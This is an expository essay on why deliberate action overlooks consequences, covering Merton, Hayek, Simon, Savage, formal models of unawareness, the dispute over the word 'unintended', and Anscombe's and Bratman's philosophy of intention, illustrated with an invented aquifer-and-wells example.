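# Why deliberate action overlooks consequences, and how unintended effects grow with the scale of a technology

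## The claim and the terms it uses

Unintended consequences are effects of a deliberate action that the person acting did not aim for. Some do damage, while others are welcome, as when a drug for one illness also helps with another. The American sociologist Robert Merton gave the subject one of its first systematic treatments in a 1936 paper, and philosophers, economists and engineers have worked on it since. Much of that work is relevant to the claim that people who act deliberately consider only some of the factors that matter to their action, and that the effects of what they leave out grow as the action involves more parts or as more people repeat it.

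*Why does technology create new problems for each one it solves?*, a Guardian article of July 2025, retells the anthropologist Sander van der Leeuw's explanation of why deliberate action overlooks consequences. People who face a problem build a mental model of the part of the world that seems to matter, and act on that model. They often solve the problem, but the new technology also affects things the model left out.

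*A World of Views* (2014) describes technology as amplification, a way of doing more with less, and adds that the same processes amplify errors and accidents. This description leaves open how fast the unwanted effects grow with scale, and whether they grow faster than the benefits.

The last question is whether anyone can foresee such effects, or at least limit them. In *Better anticipating unintended consequences*, Andrews asks whether people who want the benefits of innovation must accept its harms. He points out that courts mostly react to obvious wrongs and that legislators often want evidence of harm before they act.

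### An invented example: wells over one aquifer

This example uses an invented valley and round numbers to keep the arithmetic easy. The valley sits above an aquifer, a layer of rock that holds water. Rain adds 5 million cubic metres to the aquifer each year, on top of a store of 20 million. Each well draws 10,000 cubic metres a year. The example also assumes that a pump yields the same amount until the store is empty, and that no owner has a gauge of the water level.

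With up to 500 wells, the owners take no more water than the rain replaces, so the valley has no lasting loss. Each well beyond 500 takes 10,000 cubic metres a year out of the store. With *n* wells, where *n* is more than 500, the store loses 10,000 × (*n* − 500) cubic metres a year and lasts 2,000 ÷ (*n* − 500) years.

| Wells | Yearly draw (cubic metres) | Yearly loss from the store | Years until the store is empty |
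|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000,000 | none | never |
| 500 | 5,000,000 | none | never |
| 501 | 5,010,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| 600 | 6,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 10,000,000 | 5,000,000 | 4 |

With 600 wells, the valley uses up its stored water in 20 years. No digger wanted that, and none could observe it from one well, because a pump gives its 10,000 cubic metres whether the valley holds 400 wells or 600. Each well also contributes very little. A 601st would make the water run out only about ten weeks sooner.

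Real farmers have done much the same. SMU's *Local Optimization/Unintended Consequences*, course notes from a physics department in Texas, describes a farmer whose pumping might do little harm if he were alone. But every other farmer pumps too, and together they draw the aquifer down until too little water remains for irrigation. The notes treat overfishing as the same kind of problem.

Every pump in the invented valley works as its maker promised. The technology writer Kevin Kelly separates problems that arise because a technology works imperfectly from problems that arise because it works perfectly. *How can we classify negative effects of new technologies*, a forum post, starts from this distinction and tries to define finer categories. The first category, which fits the wells, is effects that are not a problem in small-scale use but are bad at large scale.

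### What an agent leaves out

An *intentional action* is something a person does on purpose, for a reason. "Deliberate action" and "purposive action" mean the same thing. A farmer acts intentionally when he drills a well to water his beans, but not when he trips over the drill.

A *consideration* is a fact or possible consequence that would count for or against an action if the agent attended to it. The rate at which the aquifer refills is a consideration for the farmer even if he has never heard of aquifers, but the colour of his neighbour's pump is not.

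*Myopia* means leaving out some considerations when acting. These can be future effects, as the word ordinarily suggests, but also effects on other people or the way one action combines with another. A person can leave out one of these without leaving out the others. A smoker who lights a cigarette without thinking of his lungs at sixty leaves out a later effect. A driver who blocks a bus lane for five minutes leaves out an immediate effect on other people. A patient who adds a second medicine to the first without asking whether they go together leaves out an interaction, though the harm would be his own and might come within the hour.

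The well owners could miss all of this at once, because the loss is years away, will fall partly on whoever farms there later, and comes only from all the wells combined. Correcting one omission does not correct the others. For example, an owner who cares a great deal about his grandchildren still doesn't know how many wells his neighbours have dug.

Organisations also overlook consequences. Hudson Institute's *Ways to Go Wrong* argues that institutions work to fixed criteria, which tend to leave out the long-run future and the larger community. Only the chief executive is responsible for fitting a familiar part of a problem into a newly discovered whole, and the chief executive has more urgent work. The institute wanted policy researchers to act as a "lobby for the future".

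Myopia in this sense does not imply stupidity or selfishness. Edge's *The Seen and the Unseen*, which draws on the nineteenth-century French economist Frédéric Bastiat, is harsher and blames bad policy on people who look only at a proposal's benefits and ignore damage that is more distant and harder to foresee. It concludes that a rational assessment should consider all the effects. That standard is very demanding, and part of the dispute is whether anyone could meet it.

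### Intended, foreseen and unforeseen effects

An *unintended effect* is one that the agent neither aims at nor chooses as a means. When a dentist drills a tooth to repair it, the repair is the aim and the drilling is the means. The soreness afterwards is unintended, although the dentist fully expects it. An *unforeseen effect* is one that the agent did not expect when acting, such as a reaction to the anaesthetic in a patient with no known allergies. Unintended effects can therefore be foreseen or unforeseen.

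In *The Unanticipated Consequences of Technology*, Healy gives the larger example of a nuclear power plant on a coast. Its builders intend to produce electricity. They also expect the plant to warm the nearby sea, which they accept but don't want. An unforeseen harm might be that a new predatory fish evolves in the warmed water and destroys the existing species. An unforeseen benefit might be the discovery of safer ways to run a reactor.

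Healy also lists a major explosion, but classes it as an anticipated effect because the builders had thought of it and judged it improbable. Builders who have thought of an explosion can estimate its chance, insure against it and put up a containment wall. They can do none of this for a fish they have never thought of. *Unawareness* means not having thought of a possibility at all, as distinct from thinking it improbable. If the explosion happened, it would be unforeseen in the sense that nobody expected it, but the builders would have been aware that it was possible. Unawareness is likely with new technology because, as the economic historian Joel Mokyr says in Bocconi University's *Is Technology our Enemy?*, many inventions work before anyone understands how or why.

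Writers on the subject often use "unintended" and "unanticipated" interchangeably, but Do, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *That's important, but*, distinguish them. Unanticipated consequences, in Merton's usage, are always unintended, but an agent may foresee a consequence without intending it. A company, for example, may truthfully call a harm unintended even though it expected that harm. According to the critics Parvin and Pollock, whom Do and colleagues quote, confusing the two terms may lead people to "abdicate responsibility for the perfectly foreseeable consequences of particular decisions".

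An unforeseen effect may still be foreseeable. Friedrichs imagines a carp with a little practical reason. Like any fish, it wants to bite the worm, but it can also predict the hook, so a clever carp would nibble and get away. He concludes that a wider view makes some unwanted effects predictable, though he adds that it will not help in every case. It would help in the valley, where an official who knew the number of wells and the yearly refill could work out with a simple calculation when the wells would run dry, while 600 owners went on pumping in good faith.

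### Parts, copies and interactions

A *compositional action* consists of many smaller actions or parts, each chosen for its own purpose, whose effects combine. When a hospital is built, for example, the electrician places the sockets for the equipment, the plumber runs the pipes by the shortest route, and an administrator sites the wards near the lifts. Compositional action doesn't need an overall planner, so settling the valley one well at a time also counts.

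*Size* is the number of parts in a compositional action or a technology. *Reach* is the number of copies or users of a technology, and how far and how long its effects extend. A particle accelerator has an enormous number of parts and may be the only one of its kind. A paper clip is a single piece of bent wire with copies in almost every office in the world. The same count can serve for either measure, depending on what one takes as the whole. The valley's irrigation, considered as one action with 600 parts, has a size of 600. If the pump is considered as a product instead, 600 is the number of copies in use, and the size is the number of components in each pump.

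The two measures raise separate worries, and the encyclopedia entry *Unintended Consequences* touches on both. It observes that a system's effects become harder to anticipate as the system becomes more complex, which is a worry about size. It also observes that people may put an innovation to unplanned uses with surprising results, and more users mean more chances for this to happen. O'Reilly's *Ethics at scale* describes a case where the harm comes mostly from reach. The American retailer Target analysed what customers bought and sent some of them coupons for nappies. A pharmacist also learns private things from purchases, but the article argues that a pharmacist's conduct is not comparable with a system that puts everyone's privacy at risk. It argues that problems that might be innocent enough one at a time become serious when a company repeats them across a whole population.

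An *interaction* is an effect that arises only when two or more parts or copies are present together. Household bleach and ammonia are safe when stored separately but give off a toxic gas when mixed. We can find an interaction by comparing the combined effect of the parts with the effect of each part alone. In the invented valley, 300 wells cause no lasting loss, and neither would another 300 by themselves, but all 600 together cause a loss of a million cubic metres a year. The yearly draw involves no such interaction, since 600 wells take 600 times what one well takes. Measuring one well is therefore enough to calculate the total draw, but not to discover the loss.

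Healy attributes much of the trouble to what models leave out. Any model of a real system omits some components, he writes, and even more of the relations among them, and surprises may come from those missing relations. In his example, a driver on a motorway slows down to look at an accident, the driver behind responds according to skill, mood and perhaps sobriety, and nobody controls the result. The number of possible combinations also rises faster than the number of parts, which is one reason to expect a system's size to matter.

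### Bounds and cluelessness

A *bound* is a limit that an effect is guaranteed, or shown to be likely, not to exceed. Geology sets one in the valley, where the owners cannot drain more than the 20 million cubic metres in the store plus what the rain adds. A law could set a tighter one. If the authorities issued 500 permits and fitted each pump with a meter that cut it off at 10,000 cubic metres a year, the yearly draw could not exceed the refill. Other bounds are only probable, such as the height of a levee that the river overtops in about one year in a hundred.

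Somebody can set a bound without knowing what would happen beyond it, and the owners could obey the permit law without knowing about aquifers. But a bound limits only the effect it was set for, so a cap on pumping would not stop fertiliser running off the newly watered fields.

*Cluelessness* means having no adequate basis for judging whether an action's total consequences are better or worse than those of its alternative. Suppose a doctor saves a child's life. The child may have descendants for centuries, and some of them will do good and some harm. The doctor knows that the rescue is good for the child and the family, but she may have no adequate basis for judging everything that follows from it. According to *The Cluelessness Objection*, the philosopher James Lenman calls the consequences that an agent can know about "visible" and the entirely unknowable ones "invisible".

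Definitions of cluelessness vary. Friederich, in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, reports a looser usage, in which agents are clueless if they cannot predict some ethically important consequences of what they do. The well owners are clueless in this sense but may not be in the stricter one, since a person can miss an important effect and still have good grounds for thinking the action better overall than its alternative. Cluelessness also differs from unawareness. The doctor has thought of the descendants but cannot weigh what they will do.

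### A weak and a strong reading

People who invoke unintended consequences may mean either of two claims. The weak claim is that anyone who acts, however carefully, leaves some considerations unexamined. The SMU notes take this view, stating that no individual can understand all the possibilities and interactions in a complex world. The strong claim is that large actions must have large, unforeseeable harms. *The Inherent Unavoidability and Unpredictability of Unintended Consequences*, a chapter of the book *Techno-Fix*, comes close to this claim as summarized by the bookseller Canadian Course Readings. According to the summary, humans cannot substantially modify natural systems without creating unanticipated and undesirable consequences, and modern science is by its nature unable to predict all the harmful side effects.

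Many positions lie in between. *Design Ltd* (2012), on the design of computer systems for workplaces, holds that unintended consequences are certain no matter how diligent the planning, but that they may be good or bad. It cites with approval the view that the only way to eliminate the risks of such systems is not to build them. *Restricted Complexity, General Complexity*, by the French thinker Edgar Morin, proposes an "ecology of action", in which an action escapes the intention behind it once it enters its environment, and sometimes leads to the opposite of what the agent wanted. Gorbachev's reforms, for example, were meant to save the Soviet Union but contributed to its break-up. Morin claims universal value for the principle, but says only that the reversal happens "sometimes". *Massive consequences*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, offers the hypothesis that chaotic side effects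 are so much larger than intended effects that any choice is almost as likely to turn out badly as to turn out well. This hypothesis implies that side effects are large and unpredictable, but not that they are harmful on average.

The two readings need different kinds of evidence. A general argument about the limits of knowledge, time and attention could establish the weak one. The strong one is a claim about what large actions do, so establishing it would require comparing large actions that went wrong with those that went well. It would also require some way of telling harms that nobody could have foreseen from harms that somebody merely failed to foresee. Even the raw record may be skewed. A reader commenting under Econlib's *The Valence of Unintended Consequences* remarked that people generally try to take credit for happy accidents as part of the plan. If this one commenter's impression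 is right, the surprises that people still remember as surprises will be disproportionately bad.

A dispute about climate engineering shows how confusing the readings can spoil an argument. Climate engineering is deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate to counter global warming. *Higher-order Logic as Lingua Franca* (2020) formalised arguments from that debate so that a computer could check them. In one, critics argue that climate engineering is wrong because it has troubling side effects. The software confirmed that the conclusion follows, but only with the unstated premise that any action with such side effects is wrong. Defenders reply that nobody ever completely foresees the consequences of an action, and that cutting emissions is also, to some extent, an irreversible intervention with unforeseen side effects. If the critics' premise covers every unforeseen side effect, however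 slight, then cutting emissions is wrong too, as is almost everything else people do. To single out climate engineering, the critics would have to show that its side effects are larger, more harmful or harder to reverse than those of the alternatives, a possibility that the defenders' reply does not rule out.

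## Limited knowledge and the cost of thinking (1936 to 1955)

### Merton's five sources

Merton's paper, *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*, defines purposive action as conduct that involves motives and therefore a choice between alternatives. The agent need not have a clear purpose or pursue it rationally. Merton was mainly interested in organised action, such as government policy, because organisations usually write down their aims. Even then, he warned, planners may claim afterwards that they intended whatever happened.

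Merton traced failures of anticipation to five sources, beginning with ignorance. Some consequences are hard to know in advance because many forces interact and a small initial difference can lead to a large difference in the outcome. People also have limited time and energy, and they need both for things other than studying consequences. Merton thought an economy made up only of social engineers would be no more workable than one made up only of laundrymen. Someone who waits until every doubt is gone will never act. *The “Merton Classification” in Sociology of the Unintended and Unexpected* (Mica, 2015) lists complexity as a separate source, though Merton discussed it as part of ignorance.

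The second source is error. A person can misjudge the present situation, wrongly predict how it will develop, choose the wrong action, or carry out the right one badly. Merton's main example is habit. A method that has worked many times becomes automatic, and the person using it stops asking whether the conditions that made it work still hold.

Merton called the third source the "imperious immediacy of interest", meaning that a person wants the immediate result so much that he ignores other consequences. One of his examples, which he admitted was somewhat fantastic, came from the Italian philosopher Giambattista Vico, who wrote that men carried women into caves to satisfy their desires out of God's sight and so founded the family. Another was Adam Smith's investor, who seeks only his own profit but also increases the income of society. Neither result is a disaster, and Merton insisted that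 unforeseen effects need not be undesirable.

The fourth source is basic values, which lead people to disregard an action's consequences because their values require the action. Merton's example was the sociologist Max Weber's account of Protestants who worked hard and spent little as a religious duty. This made them rich, and their wealth then undermined their austerity.

The last source of unintended consequences is that a public prediction about society can change how people act, and so prevent what it predicted. Marx predicted that wealth would become concentrated while workers grew poorer. Socialists spread the prediction, which led workers to organise and bargain collectively, and their bargaining slowed the trend. Astronomers don't have this problem, because predicting the path of Halley's comet doesn't change its orbit.

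A more careful agent could avoid many of these failures. Error is a failing by definition. Letting a strong interest crowd out calculation is usually a failing too, because a person who badly wants a result has every reason to calculate well. But care may not prevent the effects of acting on basic values. A Protestant who foresaw the effects of wealth might still have worked just as hard.

A prediction can defeat itself even when the forecaster takes ordinary care, but she can sometimes allow for the public's reaction. Suppose that 80 per cent of drivers would take a certain bridge if nobody published a forecast, and that each point above 50 in the published figure sends half a per cent of all drivers another way. If she announces 80 per cent, only 65 per cent will take the bridge, but if she announces 70 per cent, she will be right. To find that figure, however, she has to know how drivers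 respond, so the difficulty is again one of ignorance. Ignorance is the source of unforeseen consequences that care can reduce but never remove, partly because being careful takes time and energy.

### Knowledge that no one person has

Sometimes other people already know the facts that a decision-maker lacks. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Hayek (1945) argued that much useful knowledge concerns particular times and places, such as which machine is standing idle or which ship is sailing half empty. The people on the spot each hold pieces of this knowledge, and the pieces sometimes contradict each other. Statistics cannot convey it to a central planner, because compiling them means lumping together things that differ in location or quality. The planner would therefore overlook such facts even with unlimited time to think.

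Hayek's solution was the price system. If a tin mine closes or somebody finds a new use for tin, the price of tin rises and its users try to use less. Some switch to substitutes, which raises the price of those too, and the adjustment spreads through the economy. Hardly any of these people know what happened to the tin, and they don't need to. Hayek conceded that almost any event in the world might affect the decision a person ought to make, but he argued that the person needs to know only how much harder some things have become to get compared with others.

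This argument defends one kind of myopia, but only where a price reflects the effect. In the invented valley, nobody pays for the water itself, so pumping costs an owner the same whether the aquifer is full or nearly empty. The owners also lack a kind of fact Hayek did not have in mind, the total number of wells, which an official can compile more easily than any farmer can. Hayek acknowledged that well-chosen experts might be best placed to command scientific knowledge. Whether the person on the spot or the central office will overlook more therefore depends on the effect.

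### Satisficing and small worlds

Hayek's tin users still have to decide what to do about the new price. The American social scientist Herbert Simon doubted that people make such decisions in the way economists assumed. According to EBSCO's *Simon Publishes Administrative Behavior*, his 1947 book contrasts "economic man", who makes the best possible decision, with "administrative man", who has limited mental powers and often settles for a satisfactory one. Settling in this way is called *satisficing*. *Consideration of the origin of Herbert Simon's theory of “satisficing” (1933‐1947)* (Brown, 2004) traces the idea to the same book. From 1957 Simon used the term *bounded rationality* for the general condition of choosing with limited knowledge and ability to calculate.

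The fullest early statement came from Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). In the classical theory, a person has a set of possible actions and a set of possible outcomes. She assigns each outcome *s* a value *V*(*s*), and for each action *a* she has a probability *P*ₐ(*s*) that *s* will follow. She then chooses the action with the highest expected value:

expected value of *a* = the sum, over all outcomes *s*, of *V*(*s*) × *P*ₐ(*s*)

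To do this she must be able to specify every outcome exactly. Simon pointed out that this leaves "no room in the scheme for 'unanticipated consequences'". He knew of no evidence that people perform such calculations in choices of any complexity.

In Simon's alternative, a person sorts outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, then takes the first action she finds whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory. A man selling his house might regard $15,000 as acceptable and take the first offer of at least that much. This threshold, his *aspiration level*, rises if good offers come easily and falls if they don't.

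The method greatly reduces the amount of thinking needed. Simon estimated that eight moves by each player in the middle of a chess game allow about 10²⁴ legal variations. When he used roughly this method on two positions, he had to examine fewer than 100 variations in each. He described his evidence as "casual empiricism" and did not claim to have measured how often people choose this way.

Satisficing also makes some side effects easy to miss, because people apply the threshold only to what they have thought to judge. A seller who looks only at price will accept the first offer that is high enough, even if the buyer means to turn the house into a nightclub. Simon's model allows for several standards at once, so the seller could also require that the sale be acceptable to the neighbours, but only if he thought of them.

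The statistician Leonard Savage saw a similar limit, even though his 1954 book *The Foundations of Statistics* gave the expected-value approach one of its best-known justifications. He thought the theory applied only to simplified problems, which he called *small worlds*. *Making decisions in large worlds* explains the idea through two proverbs that Savage used: in a small world it is always feasible to look before you leap, but in a large world there are some bridges you cannot cross until you come to them.

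Savage's best-known example of a small world is a cook making an omelette. She has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth that may be rotten. She can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it first, or throw it away. Since the egg is either good or rotten, a table of her choices has only six outcomes. Using the saucer protects the omelette from a rotten egg but leaves more washing up. The table leaves out the possibility that a guest is allergic to eggs, and the cook couldn't discover this omission from the table alone. Savage knew that nobody could include everything. Fully following the principle "look before you leap" would mean choosing a single, detailed policy for the rest of one's life, and he doubted that people could plan even a picnic that way.

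### A thousand considerations

When thinking takes time and effort, a person may be right to leave some considerations out. In an invented example, a manufacturer could examine 1,000 considerations before releasing a product, at a cost of 1 unit each. Each has a 1 in 250 chance of revealing an improvement worth 100 units. The expected gain from examining one is therefore 0.4 units, which is less than the cost, so the manufacturer does better to ignore each of them. On average, ignoring all 1,000 means missing four improvements, worth 400 units in total.

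By ignoring all 1,000, however, it forgoes an expected 400 units. On average, four of the considerations matter. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one matters is about 98 per cent. The manufacturer can therefore be almost certain that it is overlooking something important, while being right to ignore every item on the list. An overlooked effect is not, by itself, evidence of carelessness. (The sums would change if one examination served many users, since the gain would then multiply while the cost stayed the same.)

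A shrewd manufacturer would look for a shortcut. Suppose a consultant offers, for 50 units, to pick out the 100 considerations most worth examining. Her selection will include all the important ones if her method works perfectly, but will be no better than random if it is useless.

| Policy | Cost | Expected gain | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examine nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Examine everything | 1,000 | 400 | −600 |
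| Hire the consultant, whose method works | 150 | 400 | +250 |
| Hire the consultant, whose method is useless | 150 | 40 | −110 |

If these are the only two possibilities, she is worth hiring when the chance that her method works is above about 31 per cent. But the manufacturer has to estimate that chance. It could pay for a trial of her method to learn more, but then it would have to judge whether the trial was worth the money, and so on. Any theory that tells people to examine exactly as much as is worth examining faces this *regress* problem, because deciding what to think about also takes thought.

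Simon's house sale has the same structure. If the seller knew the probabilities of all future offers, he could calculate the lowest price he should accept each day, which equals what he can expect to get by waiting. But setting this threshold rationally takes far more information than applying it. Simon's seller therefore starts with a high price, watches the offers and adjusts. More generally, Simon argued that people could calculate how much searching is best only if they knew the costs of search, which they usually do not.

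People still make decisions despite the regress, because at some point they stop calculating and follow a rule or a habit. Some stopping points are better than others. A firm that has hired the consultant for fifty earlier products has a reasonable basis for estimating her reliability. But her record has the same weakness that Merton noticed in habit, because it comes from past conditions that a new technology may change.

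### Possibilities nobody has thought of

The calculation with 1,000 considerations assumes that the manufacturer has a list of them. A possibility nobody has thought of is not on the list, so nobody can say how likely it is or what finding it would be worth. The 0.4 was the product of those two figures, and without them the manufacturer has nothing to compare with the cost. Simon's model has the same gap. It distinguishes the actions a person considers from those that are really available, but for simplicity he did not distinguish perceived outcomes from actual ones.

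A track record can help a little. If one in ten earlier products had an effect that surprised everyone, the manufacturer can expect surprises at about that rate and set money aside for them. The economics writer Corcoran distinguishes predictably unpredictable results from radically unpredictable ones, and a record helps only with the first kind. Even then, the manufacturer can't tell from the record where to look for the surprises.

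Economists who try to describe unawareness mathematically usually represent knowledge with a *state space*, a list of all the ways the world might be. An *event* is a set of these states, such as all those in which it rains. In *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998) argued that such a model cannot represent a person who has never thought of some event, such as a farmer who has never thought that the aquifer might run dry. One short version of the proof uses four conditions that each seem plausible.

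1. If she is unaware of an event, she does not know it, and does not know that she does not know it.
2. If she is unaware of an event, she is also unaware of being unaware of it.
3. She can never know that she is unaware of this particular event, since she would have to think of it to know that.
4. She always knows that some state on the list is the true one. The technical name for this condition is *necessitation*.

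By the second condition, the farmer is unaware of her own unawareness. By the first, she therefore does not know that she fails to know about it. But the third condition means that she fails to know about it in every possible state. An event that holds in every state is the same as the trivial event in the fourth condition, which she does know. So she both knows and does not know the same thing, and the only way out is to deny that she was ever unaware. In symbols, let *K*(*E*) be the states in which she knows event *E*, *U*(*E*) those in which she is unaware of it, and *S* the whole list, with ¬ for "not":

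*U*(*E*) ⊆ *U*(*U*(*E*)) ⊆ ¬*K*(¬*K*(*U*(*E*))) = ¬*K*(*S*) = ∅

The final symbol stands for the empty set, meaning that she is unaware of *E* in no state at all.

The contradiction depends on treating two statements as the same event whenever they are true in the same states, which real people don't do. The farmer will agree that it will either rain tomorrow or not, but she may never have considered an equally trivial statement about aquifers.

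Later writers accept that people are sometimes unaware of things, but disagree about whether the standard model needs repair to represent this, and how to repair it. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004), in *Interactive Unawareness*, replaced it with a more general model of several people who are unaware of different things. A person with fewer concepts works with a less detailed list of states than someone with more. Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, keeps the standard model but revises necessitation, arguing that an unaware person's knowledge violates the original condition. *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* (2016) denies that the 1998 theorem proves the claim in its paper's title. It distinguishes three notions of awareness and concedes that the standard model may fail for one of them, but sees no reason to think it fails for the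 other two.

In 2013, the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed "reverse Bayesianism", a rule for revising beliefs when a new possibility comes to light. In ordinary Bayesian learning, a person rules out some possibilities and scales up the probabilities of the rest, keeping their ratios the same. Karni and Vierø's rule makes room for a new possibility by scaling down the probabilities of the old ones, again keeping their ratios the same. Suppose the farmer gave a probability of 0.9 to her pump working all summer and 0.1 to its breaking down. She then learns that the well might run dry and gives that a probability of 0.2. Under the rule, the other two probabilities become 0.72 and 0.08, still in a ratio of nine to one.

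Karni and Vierø also showed how a discovery enlarges the list of states. In their model, a state specifies the consequence of each available action. Two actions and two possible consequences give four states, and discovering a third consequence raises the number to nine.

The rule helps after a discovery, though the farmer still has to choose the 0.2 herself. The old ratio may not always hold, either. If a falling water table also draws sand into pumps, she has learned something about breakdowns too, and nine to one may be too optimistic. A defender could treat the sand as separate evidence, to be handled by ordinary learning, but in practice the farmer often learns both at once. The rule also gives her no warning before the discovery. In a later paper, Karni and Vierø added a placeholder for consequences that the agent cannot yet describe, which lets the farmer be cautious about surprises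 in general, but not about her well in particular.

Unawareness also matters in business because one party can profit from what another has not thought of. *The Unawareness Bibliography* lists papers on contractual traps, loopholes and the suppression of information in borrowing.

### The dispute over the word "unintended"

Those responsible for an effect sometimes foresaw it, even though others describe it as a surprise. The social scientist Frank de Zwart argued in 2015 that the phrase "unintended consequences" hides such cases. In 1936 Merton wrote almost exclusively of "unanticipated" consequences. In his later book *Social Theory and Social Structure* he used "unanticipated" and "unintended" interchangeably, and "unintended" became the standard term. Readers now tend to assume that nobody foresaw an unintended effect. De Zwart proposed calling effects that policymakers foresaw and accepted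 "permitted outcomes". *Differentiating Unintended Consequences from Unanticipated Ones* (Singh and Kotasthane, 2017) analyses his argument and modifies his framework.

China's one-child policy is one of de Zwart's main examples. The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh found that officials had expected a shortage of girls but went ahead with the policy, kept the subject out of public debate and forbade scholars to study it. In 2010, 118 boys were born in China for every 100 girls, and researchers often describe this imbalance as an unintended consequence of the policy.

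In *Unintended by Design* (2020), Parvin and Pollock argue that people who design or write about technology use the phrase "unintended consequences" to dismiss important ethical and political concerns. When a company calls a harm unintended, it may be useful to ask who accepted the risk and on whose behalf.

Critics can easily overestimate what decision-makers foresaw, because in a large organisation somebody will have warned of almost everything. If a manufacturer's staff had written a memo about each of 1,000 possible consequences, an investigator could later find the four that came true, and few people would ask about the other 996. A director who received all 1,000 memos could not have known which four to act on. De Zwart accepted that each case needs its own test.

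The Chinese case passes that test better than most, because a government has little reason to forbid research into an effect it considers improbable. A single warning found in a file after an accident would be much weaker evidence. The word "unintended" is still useful for effects that people expect. A dentist misleads nobody by calling the soreness after drilling unintended, provided he tells the patient to expect it.

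## What an intention leaves out by its nature (1957 to 1987)

The manufacturer with 1,000 considerations skipped them because examining each one cost more than it was likely to return. That reason would disappear if examining them cost nothing. But philosophers of action have argued that even a perfectly informed agent would leave things out, because anyone who intends something picks out some features of an act and not others. It matters whether she leaves those other features out of her aim or out of her thinking.

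### One act under many descriptions

The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe began the modern discussion with *Intention* (1957), in which she defined intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense of a request for the agent's reason. The question does not apply if the agent can truthfully answer that she did not know she was doing that.

This answer is often available because one act has many true descriptions. *Anscombe's Intention*, a set of extracts with commentary from God and the Good Life, includes her example of a man sawing a plank. He is also sawing oak, sawing one of Smith's planks and making a squeaky noise. He may know that he is sawing a plank without knowing that it belongs to Smith. The same act is then intentional under the description "sawing a plank" but not under "sawing Smith's plank". The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives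 the case of Oedipus, who struck a man intentionally and, with the same blow, struck his father unintentionally.

In Anscombe's best-known case, a man is pumping water into the cistern of a house. Someone has poisoned the source to kill the people who live there, party chiefs who are exterminating the Jews, in the hope that better men will replace them. The man at the pump knows all this. If someone asks why he is moving his arm, he can answer that he is working the pump, to fill the cistern, to poison the people inside. Each step in his answer gives a wider description of the same act. The pump is also clicking out a rhythm, and his arm is casting a shadow that looks, from one spot, like a face in the rockery. If someone asks why he is beating out that rhythm, he can only reply that he didn't know he was.

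Nobody could act intentionally under every true description of an action, because the descriptions are endless and most have nothing to do with the agent's reasons for acting. This would be true even of a pumper who knew them all. But most of what an intention leaves out is harmless. The pumper's shadow on the rockery, for example, is no reason for or against pumping. Anscombe's argument therefore shows that every intention leaves something out, but not that it leaves out anything important.

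She also considered a pumper who knows about the poison but says that he didn't care about it and was only doing his job. In her view, this answer does not give the kind of reason that would make the poisoning intentional, though she scoffed at the idea that a man could decide what he intends by making a little speech to himself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), however, a man paid to pump who carries on after learning of the poison does poison the household intentionally, even though he does not intend the harm. On either view, he knows about the deaths although they are no part of his aim, so an agent can be aware of an effect that his intention leaves out. This pumper is myopic because he gives the deaths no weight. A pumper who was horrified by them but pumped anyway, perhaps under threat, would not have overlooked them.

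Not knowing that a description applies to one's action is not always an excuse. Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe’s Intention, §§1-31*, discusses a professor who tells a student that the student's comment is the stupidest he has ever heard, without realising that this is rude. Speaks suggests that we blame the professor for an effect he should have known about but did not bring about intentionally. Some would say that he was intentionally rude, which would count against Anscombe's test.

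### How a plan closes a question

Anscombe concentrated on acts already under way. The American philosopher Michael Bratman wrote about plans for future action in his 1987 book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*. In his account, forming an intention settles the question of what to do, so a person can stop deliberating about it. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) built this idea into a design for an artificial agent in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*. For example, someone who has decided to attend a meeting no longer weighs everything else she might do. She works out how to get there, then drops any option that would make her miss it. This second step is the paper's *compatibility filter*.

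The filter saves time spent deliberating, during which the world can change. A hypothetical farmer, for example, has decided to irrigate his beans. Over the winter, he receives 20 proposals that conflict with this plan, such as switching to a crop that needs no water. Weighing them properly would take half an hour each, or ten hours in all. Checking whether a proposal conflicts with the plan takes one minute, so he can dismiss all 20 in 20 minutes. But one of them may have been better than irrigating the beans.

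Bratman and his co-authors wanted agents to be able to abandon plans, so they added an *override*, a list of conditions under which the agent reconsiders. The farmer might reopen the question if a proposal promises to double his income. If two of the 20 do, he spends another hour on them, bringing his total to 80 minutes. If the override is too sensitive, the agent keeps reconsidering plans that she ends up keeping. An override that isn't sensitive enough means she never considers some options that would have changed her mind, although an observer who knew her beliefs and desires might be able to tell that they would have.

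The override is also the agent's main protection against an unexpected side effect of a plan already adopted, but it works only if its conditions cover that effect. A farmer who has decided to reconsider if his pump brings up sand will react to sand, but not to a slow fall in the water table that doesn't show at his own pump.

Planning by its nature seems to require closing some questions, since a person who kept every question open would not have decided anything. But Bratman and colleagues justified the filter by the limits of real agents. They allowed that an idealised agent without such limits might work out its best action afresh at every moment, with no need to close any questions.

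### Two bombers

Bratman builds his account of side effects on a comparison of two bomber pilots. The Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* traces the case to Anscombe's remarks on terror bombing and to lectures the philosopher Jonathan Bennett gave in 1980. Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school to demoralise the enemy by killing the children. Strategic Bomber plans to bomb a munitions factory, knowing that the explosion will also destroy the school next door and kill the same children.

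Both pilots expect the deaths. Bratman argued that only Terror Bomber intends them, because the deaths play different parts in the two pilots' planning. Terror Bomber has to work out how to kill the children, for instance by finding out when the school is full. He has to reject any troop movement that would cause the enemy to evacuate the school, because it is incompatible with his plan. If the children move, he changes his target. Strategic Bomber doesn't have to work out how to kill the children, can go ahead with the troop movement, and will fly to the factory whether or not the children are still next door.

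Strategic Bomber ought to weigh the children's deaths before he decides. But if he does, he seems to be choosing a package that includes them, and since people usually intend what they choose, he seems to intend the deaths. Bratman replied that a rational agent evaluates the whole package without having to intend every item in it. Similarly, a woman who accepts a well-paid job with a long commute has weighed the commute but does not intend it. She will not look for ways to lengthen it, and if the office moves to her street, none of her plans will have failed.

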